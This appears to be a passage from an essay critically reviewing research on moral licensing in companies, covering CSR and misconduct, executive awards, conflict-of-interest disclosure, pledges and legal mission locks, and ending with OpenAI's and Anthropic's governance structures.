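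The study drew its sample from the 2002 Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue. It included only companies whose chief executive had featured in at least ten press articles of about 1,000 words, according to the University of California's press release (Nealon, 2013). This left 49 companies, including IBM, Nike and Pepsi. The data ran from 1996 to 2002, according to *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* (Bouzzine and Lueg, 2022).

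Ormiston and Wong measured good and bad conduct separately, because a company can fund schools and pollute a river in the same year. Many researchers use ratings from the firm KLD, whose analysts also rate a company's strengths and concerns separately. Subtracting concerns from strengths would hide any tendency for the two to rise together.

Companies with more CSR had more irresponsible conduct later. A company with five more good actions than another tended to have about one more bad action later. Nealon reports this as roughly every five positive actions giving a firm license to commit one negative action, but a comparison between companies does not show that the good actions caused the bad one.

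The link was stronger at companies whose chief executives scored high on "moral identity symbolization", meaning that they displayed their morality publicly through their actions. Among those who scored low, Ormiston and Wong found no significant link. They suggested that leaders who care mostly about looking moral do more symbolic good deeds and then feel licensed by them. *Getting licence or keeping consistent* (2025) found a similar result for consumers. People who scored high on the same trait showed less preference for green products after an earlier green purchase.

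A sample of 49 firms gives only a rough estimate. If each firm counts once, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, and an observed correlation of 0.30 would have a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.54. Splitting the firms by the character of their chief executives makes the estimates even rougher.

### Why good and bad records can rise together

Large companies have more money for good works, more employees who can break rules and more reporters watching them. In the invented example below, good works have no effect on misconduct.

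| Company | Good actions on record | Later bad actions on record |
|---|---|---|
| Small, fewer good works | 1 | 1 |
| Small, more good works | 3 | 1 |
| Large, fewer good works | 11 | 3 |
| Large, more good works | 13 | 3 |

Among companies of the same size, those that take more good actions behave no worse. But a researcher who ignored size would find about one extra bad action for every five extra good ones, the same ratio Nealon reports.

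Ormiston and Wong adjusted for company size, which should remove much of this problem. But companies of equal size can still attract very different amounts of attention. A chief executive who makes a show of morality probably attracts more reporters, who may then find more wrongdoing. That could explain why the link was stronger for such executives, even if they behaved no worse than others.

Bad conduct may also lead to good works. Kotchen and Moon explored this idea in their 2012 paper *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*. Suppose managers discover a leak at a plant in 1997 and start a wildlife program in 1998 to make amends, or to have something to point to if the leak becomes public. A newspaper reports the leak in 2000. The ratings then show good works followed by misconduct, although the leak came first.

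The best-known examples don't establish that social responsibility led to misconduct. Bouzzine and Lueg describe Volkswagen's rigged emissions tests as misconduct that followed well-received reports on its efforts to make its cars greener. But Volkswagen had been selling the rigged cars for years before its exposure in 2015, so some of the green publicity appeared during the cheating. Bouzzine and Lueg also cite Enron, whose former chief executive Kenneth Lay was a leading philanthropist before the company's accounting fraud came to light. Nobody knows whether Lay's giving made the fraud more likely.

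Social responsibility and misconduct may each influence the other. *The Conditional Effect of CEO Organizational Identification on the CSR-CSIR Interrelationship*, a conference paper, sets out the view that good works predict later misconduct through licensing, while misconduct predicts later good works through moral cleansing. Measuring good works before misconduct cannot distinguish licensing from cleansing, because a company that did good in 1998 may have been making up for misconduct in 1997 and may have continued the same practices in 1999.

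### Companies that beat their social targets

Perkins, Liu and colleagues, in *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation*, tried to trace how a company's social record could affect its managers' view of themselves, and then the company's conduct. They assumed managers judge their company's social performance against a target based on its past performance and that of similar companies. On this account, managers feel more moral and relax when their company beats the target, and feel less moral and try to make up for the shortfall when it misses.

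They tested this with 7,412 annual observations of companies rated by Refinitiv, a financial data provider. After adjustment for industry trends, each ten points above target predicted a drop of about 1.2 points in the CSR score over the next year and an increase of about 4.6 points in irresponsible conduct. Each ten points below target predicted an increase of about 2.1 points in the CSR score and a drop of about 4.0 points in irresponsible conduct. These figures come from the article's supplementary document.

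The results fit licensing and cleansing, but regression to the mean would look much the same. Suppose that a company's conduct never changes, and that its rating in year t is

S(t) = m + e(t)

where m is its usual rating and e(t) is that year's luck, such as whether a reporter happened to visit a factory. If its target is m, the gap between its rating and its target is e(t), and the change over the next year is

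S(t + 1) − S(t) = e(t + 1) − e(t)

Next year's luck averages zero, so a company's score is expected to return to its usual level. A company that usually scores 50 but gets 60 in a lucky year will, on average, lose ten points the next year, even if its managers change nothing. If half of the ten-point gain reflects a lasting improvement, the expected fall is five points.

Perkins and colleagues also used an index from RepRisk, a company that tracks bad news about other companies. They used the same index to measure both the gap between a company's risk and its target and the later change in risk. Companies whose index was ten points safer than their target became about 10.6 points riskier the next year, and companies ten points riskier than their target became about 5.1 points safer. We would expect a rise that closes the whole gap if the safer companies had simply had a quiet year, but Perkins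 and colleagues consider these results strong support for their theory.

Some of their other results are harder to explain by luck. Good performance had less effect on later conduct at companies with more short-term investors, who may limit what a chief executive can do. It had more effect under chief executives who valued achievement and control, although for irresponsible conduct this difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086). Both patterns fit a theory about executives' psychology, but they could also arise if ratings are steadier at some kinds of company than at others. Researchers could check this by measuring how much each company's rating usually changes from year to year.

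Perkins and colleagues also ran experiments, which avoid regression to the mean because feedback was assigned at random. Participants, most of whom had experience as managers, imagined running a company. In some experiments they read that its social performance was above target, below target or neither, and in others they were led to feel more or less moral about their own past decisions. They then decided how much to spend on good works and how far to accept something harmful, such as pollution or a cheap supplier with questionable practices.

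The table compares participants who received good news about their company or themselves with those who received neutral information. Higher numbers mean more spending on good works or more harmful conduct. The participant totals also include people who received bad news.

| Participants | Good works after good news | Good works after neutral information | Harm after good news | Harm after neutral information |
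|---|---|---|---|---|
| 415 | 4.86 | 4.93 | 43.5 | 35.8 |
| 81 | 5.43 | 5.82 | 22.6 | 27.9 |
| 88 | 5.69 | 5.76 | 29.9 | 33.0 |
| 217 | 4.71 | 4.97 | 46.8 | 40.7 |
| 689 students | 5.85 | 5.61 | 44.8 | 46.6 |

Only two of these ten comparisons showed statistically significant licensing. In the experiment with 415 people, good news increased harmful conduct by about 0.34 standard deviations. In the experiment with 81 people, good news reduced spending on good works.

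The second result may reflect sensible budgeting rather than morality. The instructions told participants that CSR competed with other priorities, so those who learned that the company had beaten its social target might have moved money elsewhere for that reason. Perkins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 88 people and more neutral wording, and the overall difference disappeared. It did appear among participants who made the CSR decision before the supplier decision, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Participants who felt more moral were also less willing to use the questionable supplier, which is moral consistency.

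Bad news had a more consistent effect. In all five experiments, participants who received it spent more on good works than those who received neutral information. The results are therefore better evidence that executives compensate for a poor record than that they exploit a good one. In a further experiment with 287 people, those led to feel highly moral gave less than those led to feel less moral. The experiment had no neutral group, so this result does not distinguish licensing from compensation.

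### Awards for chief executives

In the working paper *Moral Licensing at the Top*, Bouwman and Indriawan (2025) examined whether winning an award from an organization such as *Forbes*, *Fortune* or Ernst & Young gives a chief executive a personal moral license. Using American data from 2005 to 2022, they compared the change in air pollution at winners' companies after the award with the change at similar companies whose chief executives had not won. They measured pollution by the cost of the damage it caused.

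Pollution at the winners' companies rose by about 14% relative to matched companies, and the difference lasted for up to five years. If two matched companies had each been causing $10 million of damage a year, the winner's company would then cause about $1.4 million more a year than the other.

This design has an advantage over studies that use CSR ratings both to identify good companies and to measure their later conduct, because chance variation in pollution data does not affect who wins a *Forbes* award. But the prizes recognize business success rather than good deeds. Bouwman and Indriawan acknowledge this and argue that exceptional success can make a leader seem more moral and more entitled to act freely. That stretches the definition of moral licensing, which requires a prior good act or commitment. Chief executives who think success has put them above the rules may be showing arrogance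 rather than moral licensing.

Their review of earlier research contains several other possible explanations. Awards can make chief executives overconfident or distract them with book deals and seats on other boards. They can also make shareholders less willing to oppose management, leaving chief executives freer to do what they already wanted. Winners may also run companies that are about to expand, which would increase pollution without any change in the winners' attitudes. Bouwman and Indriawan adjusted for company size and profits, but these adjustments may not fully account for expansion.

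The increase was larger where shares and similar incentives made up more of the chief executive's pay. The study also found that higher pollution went with better financial results, so these executives had more to gain from neglecting the environment. That incentive helps explain why an executive might use a moral license, but an executive with more power and no sense of moral credit would have the same incentive.

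They found a weaker effect among female chief executives, as they had predicted, because women tend to have higher moral self-regard, which they expected to protect against licensing. Perkins and colleagues, by contrast, think a raised moral self-image causes licensing. Both could be right if lasting moral standards restrain people while a temporary boost in self-image weakens that restraint, but a study that uses sex as a stand-in for self-regard cannot show this.

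A better test would compare business prizes with prizes for ethical conduct. If licensing explains the extra pollution, ethics prizes should increase pollution at least as much as business prizes do. If overconfidence or weaker oversight explains it, business prizes should have the larger effect.

### Full refunds and slow recalls

When a company recalls a product, customers can easily see whether it offers a full refund or free replacement, or only a repair kit or a discount on a future purchase. It is much harder for them to judge whether the company recalled the product as soon as it should have, because they do not know what its managers knew or when.

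Researchers tested licensing among executives using data on recalls of American consumer products up to 2014. Companies with stronger records of corporate social responsibility (CSR) were more likely to compensate customers fully but less likely to recall products proactively. The researchers concluded that CSR leads to consistent behavior when a decision clearly reveals a company's morals, and to licensing when it does not. The pattern also varied with the harm to consumers and with institutional investors' share of ownership.

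This result is more informative than a simple correlation between CSR and misconduct, which could arise because larger companies do more good and more harm. Size less obviously explains why a company would be generous with refunds but slow with recalls. The result also fits the theory of moral credentials, since a good record should help most when a decision has a respectable explanation. Managers who delay a recall can tell themselves that they are waiting for better evidence of a defect.

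The same pattern could also come from image-making, even if managers don't feel virtuous. A company that wants to look good has more reason to offer refunds that customers will notice than to announce a defect that nobody has discovered yet.

A company's generosity to customers could also slow its recalls by making them more expensive. If a company has sold 10,000 possibly faulty products at $100 each, full refunds cost $1 million, whereas repair kits at $10 each cost $100,000. A company that intends to give refunds therefore loses ten times as much if it recalls a product that turns out to be safe, so it may wait for stronger evidence.

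Laboratory research gives little support to the idea that ambiguity determines when licensing occurs. Ferguson and colleagues found licensing even for wrongs they classed, rather crudely, as blatant. In the registered replication of Monin and Miller's hiring study, choosing a Black consultant had almost no effect on how participants answered a deliberately ambiguous question. Neither result settles the matter, partly because the replication's online participants had much less at stake than executives facing a recall. But anyone who attributes the recall data to ambiguity has to explain why it did not matter more in the laboratory.

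### Honest accounts and voluntary reports

Financial reporting provides some of the best-known evidence that responsible companies behave consistently. *The Effect of CSR Reporting Requirements and Organizational Identification on Financial Misreporting* (Millar, 2016) describes a study by Kim, Park and Wier (2012), which found that companies with stronger CSR made less use of discretionary accruals, the accounting estimates that managers can adjust to make profits look better. These companies also manipulated profits less through real business decisions, and regulators took fewer accounting enforcement actions against their chief executives and finance chiefs. These results held after adjusting for financial performance and reputation.

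Prior and colleagues had reported the opposite in 2008. They argued that managers use CSR to win stakeholders' support while manipulating the accounts for their own benefit. CSR would then be a cover for misconduct, and the misconduct could be explained without licensing.

The correlation that Kim, Park and Wier found between CSR and honest accounts calls for the same caution as the findings that point to licensing. Companies with honest managers may keep honest accounts and also treat their employees well, without either practice affecting the other. The correlation therefore does not show moral consistency, which requires that doing good made the accounts more honest. It does count against the simple claim that responsible companies usually behave worse elsewhere.

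Millar ran an experiment to find out when a CSR report might make managers less honest. Participants played a division manager who had to tell stakeholders how likely the company was to have high earnings. They knew the true probability was 20%. Reporting a higher figure increased their own payment but cost the stakeholders more than the manager gained.

Some participants worked for a company that reported on its CSR voluntarily, and others for one that was legally required to. Millar reasoned that people would see a voluntary report as a sign of the company's good character, but would attribute a required one to the law. This matches the prediction from Bénabou and Tirole's model that people learn nothing about themselves from an act everyone has to perform.

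The overall increase in misreporting under voluntary disclosure was only marginally significant. The increase appeared among participants who identified weakly with the company, but not among those who identified strongly with it. Millar had expected strong identification to protect against licensing, because people would then treat the company's values as central to who they were.

Other research on vicarious licensing had found the reverse, as Millar acknowledges. In Kouchaki's 2011 experiments, a group's good deeds licensed people more when they identified more strongly with it. Someone presumably must identify with a company at least a little to feel virtuous because of it. Perhaps weak identification is enough to license people, while strong identification makes them want to live up to the company's values. But this explanation can fit almost any result unless researchers say in advance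 how much identification leads to which effect.

The comparison also leaves out companies that issue no CSR report, so participants in the voluntary group may have become less honest, which would be licensing, or those in the mandatory group may have become more honest because the mention of a legal requirement reminded them that rules are enforced. Millar measured identification with the company instead of assigning it at random, so people who identified strongly may have differed in other ways, such as being more conscientious.

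### Who holds a company's license?

A company has no conscience, so saying that it has a moral license must be shorthand for a claim about people. A good record may lead outsiders to excuse the company's misconduct, or it may make the people who run the company feel freer to do wrong.

Bouzzine and Lueg describe how one leader's license could spread through an organization. A chief executive takes credit for the company's good works and decides to do something improper. He needs employees to help and can pressure them into it. Others who notice may not intervene, because they find it hard to believe a good company would do anything bad. If he overrides the company's controls and nobody stops him, the misconduct becomes routine. When it damages the company's reputation, the company responds with more corporate social responsibility, which gives its leaders new credit.

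The proposal is useful because each step could be tested separately, but there is much less evidence for it than Bouzzine and Lueg suggest. They say that Ormiston and Wong's correlation across 49 companies and the transcription experiment have "compellingly confirmed" it. They also mistakenly say that workers in the experiment donated money themselves. The company made the donation, which matters because the question is whether people take credit for good works that are not their own.

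The experiments by Perkins and colleagues address that question more directly. In the one with 88 people, participants rated their own moral standing at 6.22 after reading that their imaginary company had beaten its social target, compared with 4.86 after neutral information. So people who imagine running a company seem to take its record personally, although these participants had no other record to judge themselves by. They did not then spend significantly less on good works or choose significantly more harm. The theory needs a link from the company's record to the executive's self-image and another from self-image to misconduct, and the first is much better supported than the second.

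Real companies also divide up the work. *The Influence of Managerial Involvement in Corporate Social Responsibility* notes that some leave CSR decisions mainly to a unit such as a sustainability committee, while others involve managers more widely. If a committee in New York funds a reforestation program and a plant manager in Ohio later skips an inspection, the company's ratings will show a good deed followed by a bad one. But no single person did both, and the plant manager may never have heard of the program. Licensing could explain the skipped inspection only if the program changed how he saw himself or what he expected to get away with.

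Chief executives may also have less control over misconduct than over good works. In a sample of 650 American companies, a chief executive's education, career and sex predicted the company's strengths in KLD's ratings but did not significantly predict its concerns. If this is generally true, an executive's sense of license would be more likely to affect how much the company gives than how many rules its employees break.

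Researchers could use changes of leadership to test whether the license belongs to the chief executive or depends on the company's reputation. If it belongs to the chief executive, pollution at a prizewinner's old company should fall back after he leaves, and pollution at his next company should rise when he arrives. If it depends on the company's reputation, his successor should inherit it. Researchers would have to study departures caused by illness or planned retirement, since a board that fires a chief executive over a scandal will probably also tell his successor to behave better.

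## Promises, pledges and legal mission locks

In most licensing experiments, people get credit for something they have already done, but a company that signs a pledge or adopts a charter has only said what it will do. A promise might license less than a deed because it is easy to make. In the simplified version of Bénabou and Tirole's model, one good deed raised the factory manager's confidence that he was a caring person from 80% to 89%, and he then refused to do another. If he instead signs a clean-air pledge that 90% of caring managers and 85% of indifferent ones would sign, his confidence rises only to 81%, so he still has enough at stake to do the next good deed.

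People may judge their own promises less harshly. Kruger and Gilovich, cited by Merritt and colleagues, found that people see their intentions as better evidence of who they are than their behavior. A manager who signed the pledge sincerely might therefore feel as virtuous as one who had paid for new filters.

A promise also gives the manager a reason to behave well that an ordinary good deed doesn't, because after signing he can't run the filters less without going back on his word. But the pledge gives him no such reason to look after his workers' safety. A promise could therefore improve conduct in the area it covers and still license worse conduct elsewhere.

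### Credit for good intentions

Some early evidence that intentions can license is open to other explanations. In a 2008 study that Merritt and colleagues describe, Tanner and Carlson asked some people how likely they would be to give blood in an ideal world, and then how likely they were to give it in reality. Their real-world estimates were much lower than those of people asked only the real-world question. Merritt and colleagues suggest that stating their ideals freed them from having to live up to them. However, their ideal-world estimates were about the same as the other group's real-world estimates. People asked only what they will do seem to give their ideals, so asking about ideals first may simply have made the real-world answers more honest.

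Khan and Dhar (2007) let people choose a free film rental. Those who expected to choose another film a week later were more likely to pick something lowbrow, such as *Ocean's Eleven*, over something like *Schindler's List*. They may have felt licensed by the serious film they planned to watch next. But someone who wants to see both films has to start with one of them, and could choose the lighter one first without feeling licensed by the plan to watch the other.

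Cascio and Plant (2015) tested the effect of planned good deeds more directly in *Prospective moral licensing*. In four studies, people who expected to do something good, such as giving blood or taking part in a fundraiser, showed more racial bias than control participants. The effect appeared for openly prejudiced responses as well as ambiguous ones. Cascio and Plant therefore attributed it to moral credits, since a plan to give blood cannot make an openly racist opinion seem unprejudiced.

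Pacific Standard's *Planning to Do Good Tomorrow Gives Us Permission to Be Bad Today* describes one of the studies, which had 94 students, none of them Black. The researchers asked some whether they would give blood if there were a blood drive in the next few weeks, and 25 said yes. Another 29 answered a question with no moral content, and 27 answered no question. Everyone then said how far they agreed with statements such as "Generally, blacks are not as smart as whites." The 25 who said yes expressed more prejudice than either other group.

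Students were randomly assigned to get the question about blood, but they chose whether to say yes. The three groups add up to 81, so the other 13 students were probably those who said no. People who agree to a stranger's request may also be more likely to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, which could look like prejudice. A fairer comparison would have included everyone who got the question, whatever they answered.

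The study was also small. If the true effect were 0.31, the average in the first meta-analysis, a study of this size would detect it about a quarter of the time, and four such studies would all detect it less than 1% of the time. The other three studies may have been larger, but four positive results out of four are a reason for caution.

Effron and Conway (2015), in *When virtue leads to villainy*, concluded that planning to do good is enough to license worse behavior. A decade later, Rotella and colleagues found only five effects based on intended good deeds, with a total of 553 participants. These effects averaged 0.53, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.92, compared with an average of 0.26 for the 42 effects based on actual behavior.

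These figures are weak evidence that promises license twice as much as deeds. The difference of 0.27 has an interval of roughly −0.14 to 0.68, and the overall test of whether the type of good deed mattered was not significant. The figures are also not corrected for publication bias, which can greatly inflate an average from so few small studies.

### Promising because something doubtful is coming

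People can also make a promise because they expect to do something morally doubtful later. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012) tested this strategic credentialing in three studies in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*. In two, participants who expected to turn down a Black job candidate first expressed more sensitivity about race. In the third, participants who expected to take a test that might reveal racial bias exaggerated how much they liked a Black candidate.

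Another experiment, which didn't involve a hiring decision, found something similar. Merritt and colleagues report that Bradley, King and Hebl told some participants they would have to write an essay against affirmative action for Hispanics. In a separate task, these participants were more likely than others to choose to write about a Hispanic friend rather than an acquaintance.

These results show that people seek moral credentials, but not that credentials change what people do later. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* therefore includes a follow-up study, in which participants who had the chance to establish credentials then favored a White person over a Black one more strongly. This part of the argument is weaker, because choosing a Black consultant had almost no effect on later choices in the large registered replication by Xiao and colleagues. People may put effort into getting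 credentials that have little effect on their later behavior.

This is why misconduct after a company's pledge is poor evidence of licensing. Researchers could avoid the problem by studying temptations that nobody could have foreseen when the pledge was signed. For example, if an unexpected rise in energy prices makes pollution controls more expensive, they could check whether companies that had already signed a pledge cut back on those controls more than similar companies that hadn't.

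### Commitment, progress and cost

Psychologists have proposed that a good deed leads to consistency when people see it as a sign of commitment, and to licensing when they see it as progress. Commitment is a reason to keep going, whereas progress makes it seem safe to attend to something else for a while. The idea comes from research on goals by Fishbach and Dhar (2005), who found that dieters led to feel they had made good progress were more likely to choose a chocolate bar over an apple. Susewind and Hoelzl (2014) applied the distinction to moral behavior.

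If this is right, a pledge should be less likely than a deed to license bad behavior, because it expresses commitment before there is any progress. The risk would come later, when the company reports that it has met 80% of its target. However, in Perkins and colleagues' work on companies that beat their social targets, good news about targets did not consistently make participants behave worse.

Whether a good deed leads to licensing may also depend on its cost. Gneezy and colleagues (2012) argued that people who do a costly good deed infer that they are the sort of person who does good, and then act accordingly. They infer little from a deed that costs nothing, so it is less likely to lead to consistency and may lead to licensing. The researchers reported support from a laboratory experiment and a field experiment. If this account is right, licensing should be less of a concern for a company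 that gives up revenue to keep a promise than for one that only issues a statement.

The self-image model does not always predict this. Suppose that half of caring managers but only 5% of indifferent ones would do a very expensive good deed. The manager who started out 80% sure that he cares would be about 98% sure after doing it. With the same values as before, he would then refuse the next, cheaper deed, because it could barely raise his confidence further. A manager who started at 20% would rise to 71% and would do the next deed. In this model, the expensive deed licenses people who already think well of themselves and encourages those who don't. Sachdeva's remark that recycling stops licensing once it no longer feels like a sacrifice also suggests that sacrifice contributes to licensing, the opposite of what Gneezy and colleagues propose.

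Neither condition has strong support. Donnelly and colleagues list both among several proposed explanations of when licensing or consistency occurs, and call the matter "not well-understood". Their replications found little licensing, and they recommend establishing one reliable demonstration of the effect before studying its limits. Relying on either idea when wording a company charter would be premature.

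### Disclosure as a license

Organizations also promise openness. A doctor who tells patients that a drug company pays her, or a bank that tells customers it profits from the funds it recommends, is disclosing a conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that such disclosure can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full design and figures.

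In the experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University played either advisers or estimators. Estimators guessed how much money was in each of six jars of coins, and earned more the closer they got. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

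In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, but only one of these groups had a note under the advice disclosing this. All advisers also privately wrote down their own best guess and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so the researchers could measure how far the advice departed from the advisers' beliefs.

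| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Exaggeration (advice minus private guess) | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
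| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

The exaggeration row does not exactly match the two rows above it because some answers are missing. Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration, an increase of about 0.7 standard deviations. With only 43 advisers in the two groups, the interval around that figure runs from about 0.1 to 1.3. The analysis left out one disclosure-group adviser's suggestions of one cent and $4,000, which seems reasonable.

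Estimators became more suspicious with disclosure. The gap between the advice and their own guess was about $2.50 larger, though this difference was not significant. But the advice had risen by $4, so they didn't discount it enough. They also earned less, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.052).

The harm to estimators is less clear than the change in advice. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the average guess with disclosure was almost exactly that. People tended to underestimate the amount, so exaggerated advice pushed their guesses towards the truth. Individual errors were still larger with disclosure because the guesses were more scattered.

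A second experiment in Cain's dissertation fixed this problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people could estimate better. It had 261 participants, and each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds. Advisers paid for high guesses exaggerated by $31,351 without disclosure and by $51,562 when they had to write the disclosure by hand. The difference was significant in the original analysis, but a test using only these two groups gives a p-value of about 0.05. Estimators earned an average of $0.87 per house with disclosure and $1.37 without it.

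Cain and his co-authors offered two explanations. Advisers might feel that "the audience has been warned" and so feel less guilty about misleading it, which the researchers called moral licensing. Or advisers might expect estimators to discount the advice, and exaggerate more to make up for it. The two experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) later examined both in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* as ways disclosure could make advice worse.

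Even the guilt explanation does not fit the usual definition of moral licensing very well. The advisers did not choose to disclose, so they had done nothing that reflected well on them. If a warning makes the adviser feel that estimators can look after themselves, it works as a safeguard, and relying on it is closer to risk compensation. A study could test for licensing by comparing advisers who choose to disclose with advisers whose conflict somebody else reveals. It would be better evidence of licensing if only the voluntary disclosers gave worse advice and the researchers could rule out differences in who volunteers.

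Later tests have had mixed results. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication of the 2011 work, by Sah in 2019, and classes it as successful. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure, but Sah found little or no effect on the people they advised. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, had agents advise clients about coin jars in a market where reputation mattered. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when agents compete for clients.

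*Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* reports an experiment that tested the moral explanation more directly by measuring how advisers expected people to react to their advice. Advisers did not expect disclosure to make much difference, and they did not find deception more acceptable after disclosing. These results count against both explanations, at least in that setting.

Other researchers have found that disclosure can improve advice. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews experiments in which disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation (Koch and Schmidt) or when the people they advised could punish them (Church and Kuang). Sah argued that disclosure also reduces bias in medicine, where doctors are expected to put patients first.

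Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt told advisers the true value to within a narrow range, so advice outside that range was plainly a lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an adviser who gave bad advice was certain to pay a penalty if the investor asked for one. But in the coin-jar experiment, an adviser who suggested $24 might have believed it. Real doctors and bankers usually have similar deniability, and often do not realize that they are biased.

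This objection is reasonable, although Cain is defending his own finding. It also implies that disclosure is most dangerous when nobody can tell good advice from bad. The theory of moral credentials makes a similar prediction, but the wider licensing literature does not support it. Rotella and colleagues rated the ambiguity of the later behavior in 144 effects and found no significant difference in licensing. The average effect was 0.18 for the least ambiguous behavior and 0.27 for the most ambiguous.

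### What companies do after they sign

In August 2019, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, issued a statement promising to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compared the signatories with other companies in the same industries and found that the signatories broke environmental and labor rules more often and paid more in penalties.

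This is evidence that the statement was a poor guide to how companies behave, but it doesn't show whether signing made them behave worse. That would require figures from before and after the statement for both signatories and other companies. The table gives four invented patterns, in violations per company per year.

| Signatories before | Signatories after | Others before | Others after | What happened |
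|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | Signing changed nothing |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Signatories improved |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | Signatories failed to improve as others did |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 | Signatories got worse |

A comparison of only the years after signing would show signatories behaving worse than other companies in every row, including the one where they improved. Only the last two rows could reflect licensing. In the third, signatories may have relaxed because of the statement, or they may not have been affected by something that improved the other companies, such as a new regulation in the states where those companies operate. Even the last row could instead reflect strategic credentialing.

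Signatories of the Principles for Responsible Investment, which the United Nations supports, promise to take environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues into account. In *Analyzing Active Fund Managers' Commitment to ESG*, Kim and Yoon found that American mutual funds attracted more money after signing but did not improve the ESG scores of their portfolios. This does not show licensing, which would require signing to make the scores lower than they would otherwise have been.

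In *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?*, Gibson Brandon and colleagues found that signatories outside the United States held portfolios with better ESG scores than other investors did. American signatories scored no better than non-signatories, and some scored worse, including those that signed late or had recently performed poorly. Investors who sign after a bad year may well be trying to win back clients. The promise would then be a form of marketing, which doesn't require anyone to have felt virtuous.

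The evidence on benefit corporations is even thinner, with little published research on whether they break rules more or less often than comparable companies. Many are small and privately owned, so they disclose less than listed companies. Founders who adopt the status may also have cared more about the mission from the start, so a company's record, good or bad, would not show whether the status improves conduct or licenses misconduct.

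### What a mission lock adds

Unlike a pledge, a legal mission lock can change which decisions are possible and who makes them, whether or not it makes anyone feel virtuous. If a charter forbids a company to sell a nature reserve, a manager who feels licensed still cannot sell it.

Legal mission locks vary widely in how much they limit managers' discretion. A prohibition removes an option unless somebody amends the charter, while a veto allows it only with another person's consent. The power to appoint directors is less direct, because the appointees still have to notice a problem and act on it. A lock can also work through ownership, as at Patagonia, the American clothing company. In 2022, its owners put all the voting shares in a trust set up to protect its environmental purpose, and gave the non-voting shares, which carry most of the economic value, to a nonprofit.

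Public benefit corporation status is a much weaker constraint, because it legally allows directors to put the mission ahead of profit but doesn't require them to. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, directors decide how to weigh shareholders' interests against the stated benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty to weigh these interests, so a community that the company was meant to help cannot.

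A simple calculation shows how a lock could constrain a company even if it also licenses the people who run it. Let x be the number of risky plans managers would pursue without the lock, and e the number they add because the lock makes them feel virtuous. Let c be the share of plans that reach an independent body, and v the share of those that it blocks. The number that go ahead is then

(x + e) × (1 − c × v)

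and the lock reduces risk overall if

c × v > e ÷ (x + e)

Suppose managers would normally pursue 20 risky plans, and the lock leads them to pursue 10 more. If the independent body reviews all 30 and blocks half, 15 go ahead, fewer than without the lock. If only 40% of the plans reach the body and it blocks half of those, 24 go ahead, because the veto covers too few decisions to offset the licensing.

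The laboratory evidence suggests that a fairly weak veto might be enough to offset moral licensing. In List and Momeni's transcription experiment, a donation message raised the share of workers who cheated by about a quarter. If a mission lock increased risky plans by the same proportion, a body with a veto could cancel the increase by stopping about one in five of those plans. There is no particular reason to expect executives to respond as those workers did, but the licensing effect would have to be several times larger to outweigh a veto that covered most important decisions.

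The calculation assumes that the lock does not affect the body in the same way. Trustees may also feel virtuous about the company's mission, or struggle to believe that its managers would be reckless. Because they have no financial stake, they lose nothing by blocking a profitable plan, but they still may not know what the managers know. If they depend on managers for information, managers can keep c low by describing a risky plan as routine or dividing it into steps too small to need approval.

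Managers may also take more risks because they expect the trustees to catch their mistakes, an effect called risk compensation. To distinguish this from moral licensing, researchers could study companies whose trustees lose their veto while the mission stays in the charter. Managers who had been relying on the trustees should then become more careful, whereas managers who felt licensed by the mission should not, because the mission is still there and the trustees can no longer block their decisions.

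## Mission structures at OpenAI and Anthropic, and conduct under them

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are both public benefit corporations, and each has a second body meant to protect its mission. OpenAI's is a nonprofit that appoints the company's directors and can stop the release of a model. Anthropic's is a trust that elects directors but has no say over individual models.

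### OpenAI's Charter and its nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2018 it published a Charter on how it would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

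It would be hard to hold OpenAI to this promise, because OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to AGI. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI, on the grounds that safety advocacy alone would not be enough. An executive could therefore cite the Charter as a reason either to slow down or to speed up.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped how much investors could earn from it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the cap was meant to remove any incentive for the company to pursue unlimited profit and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

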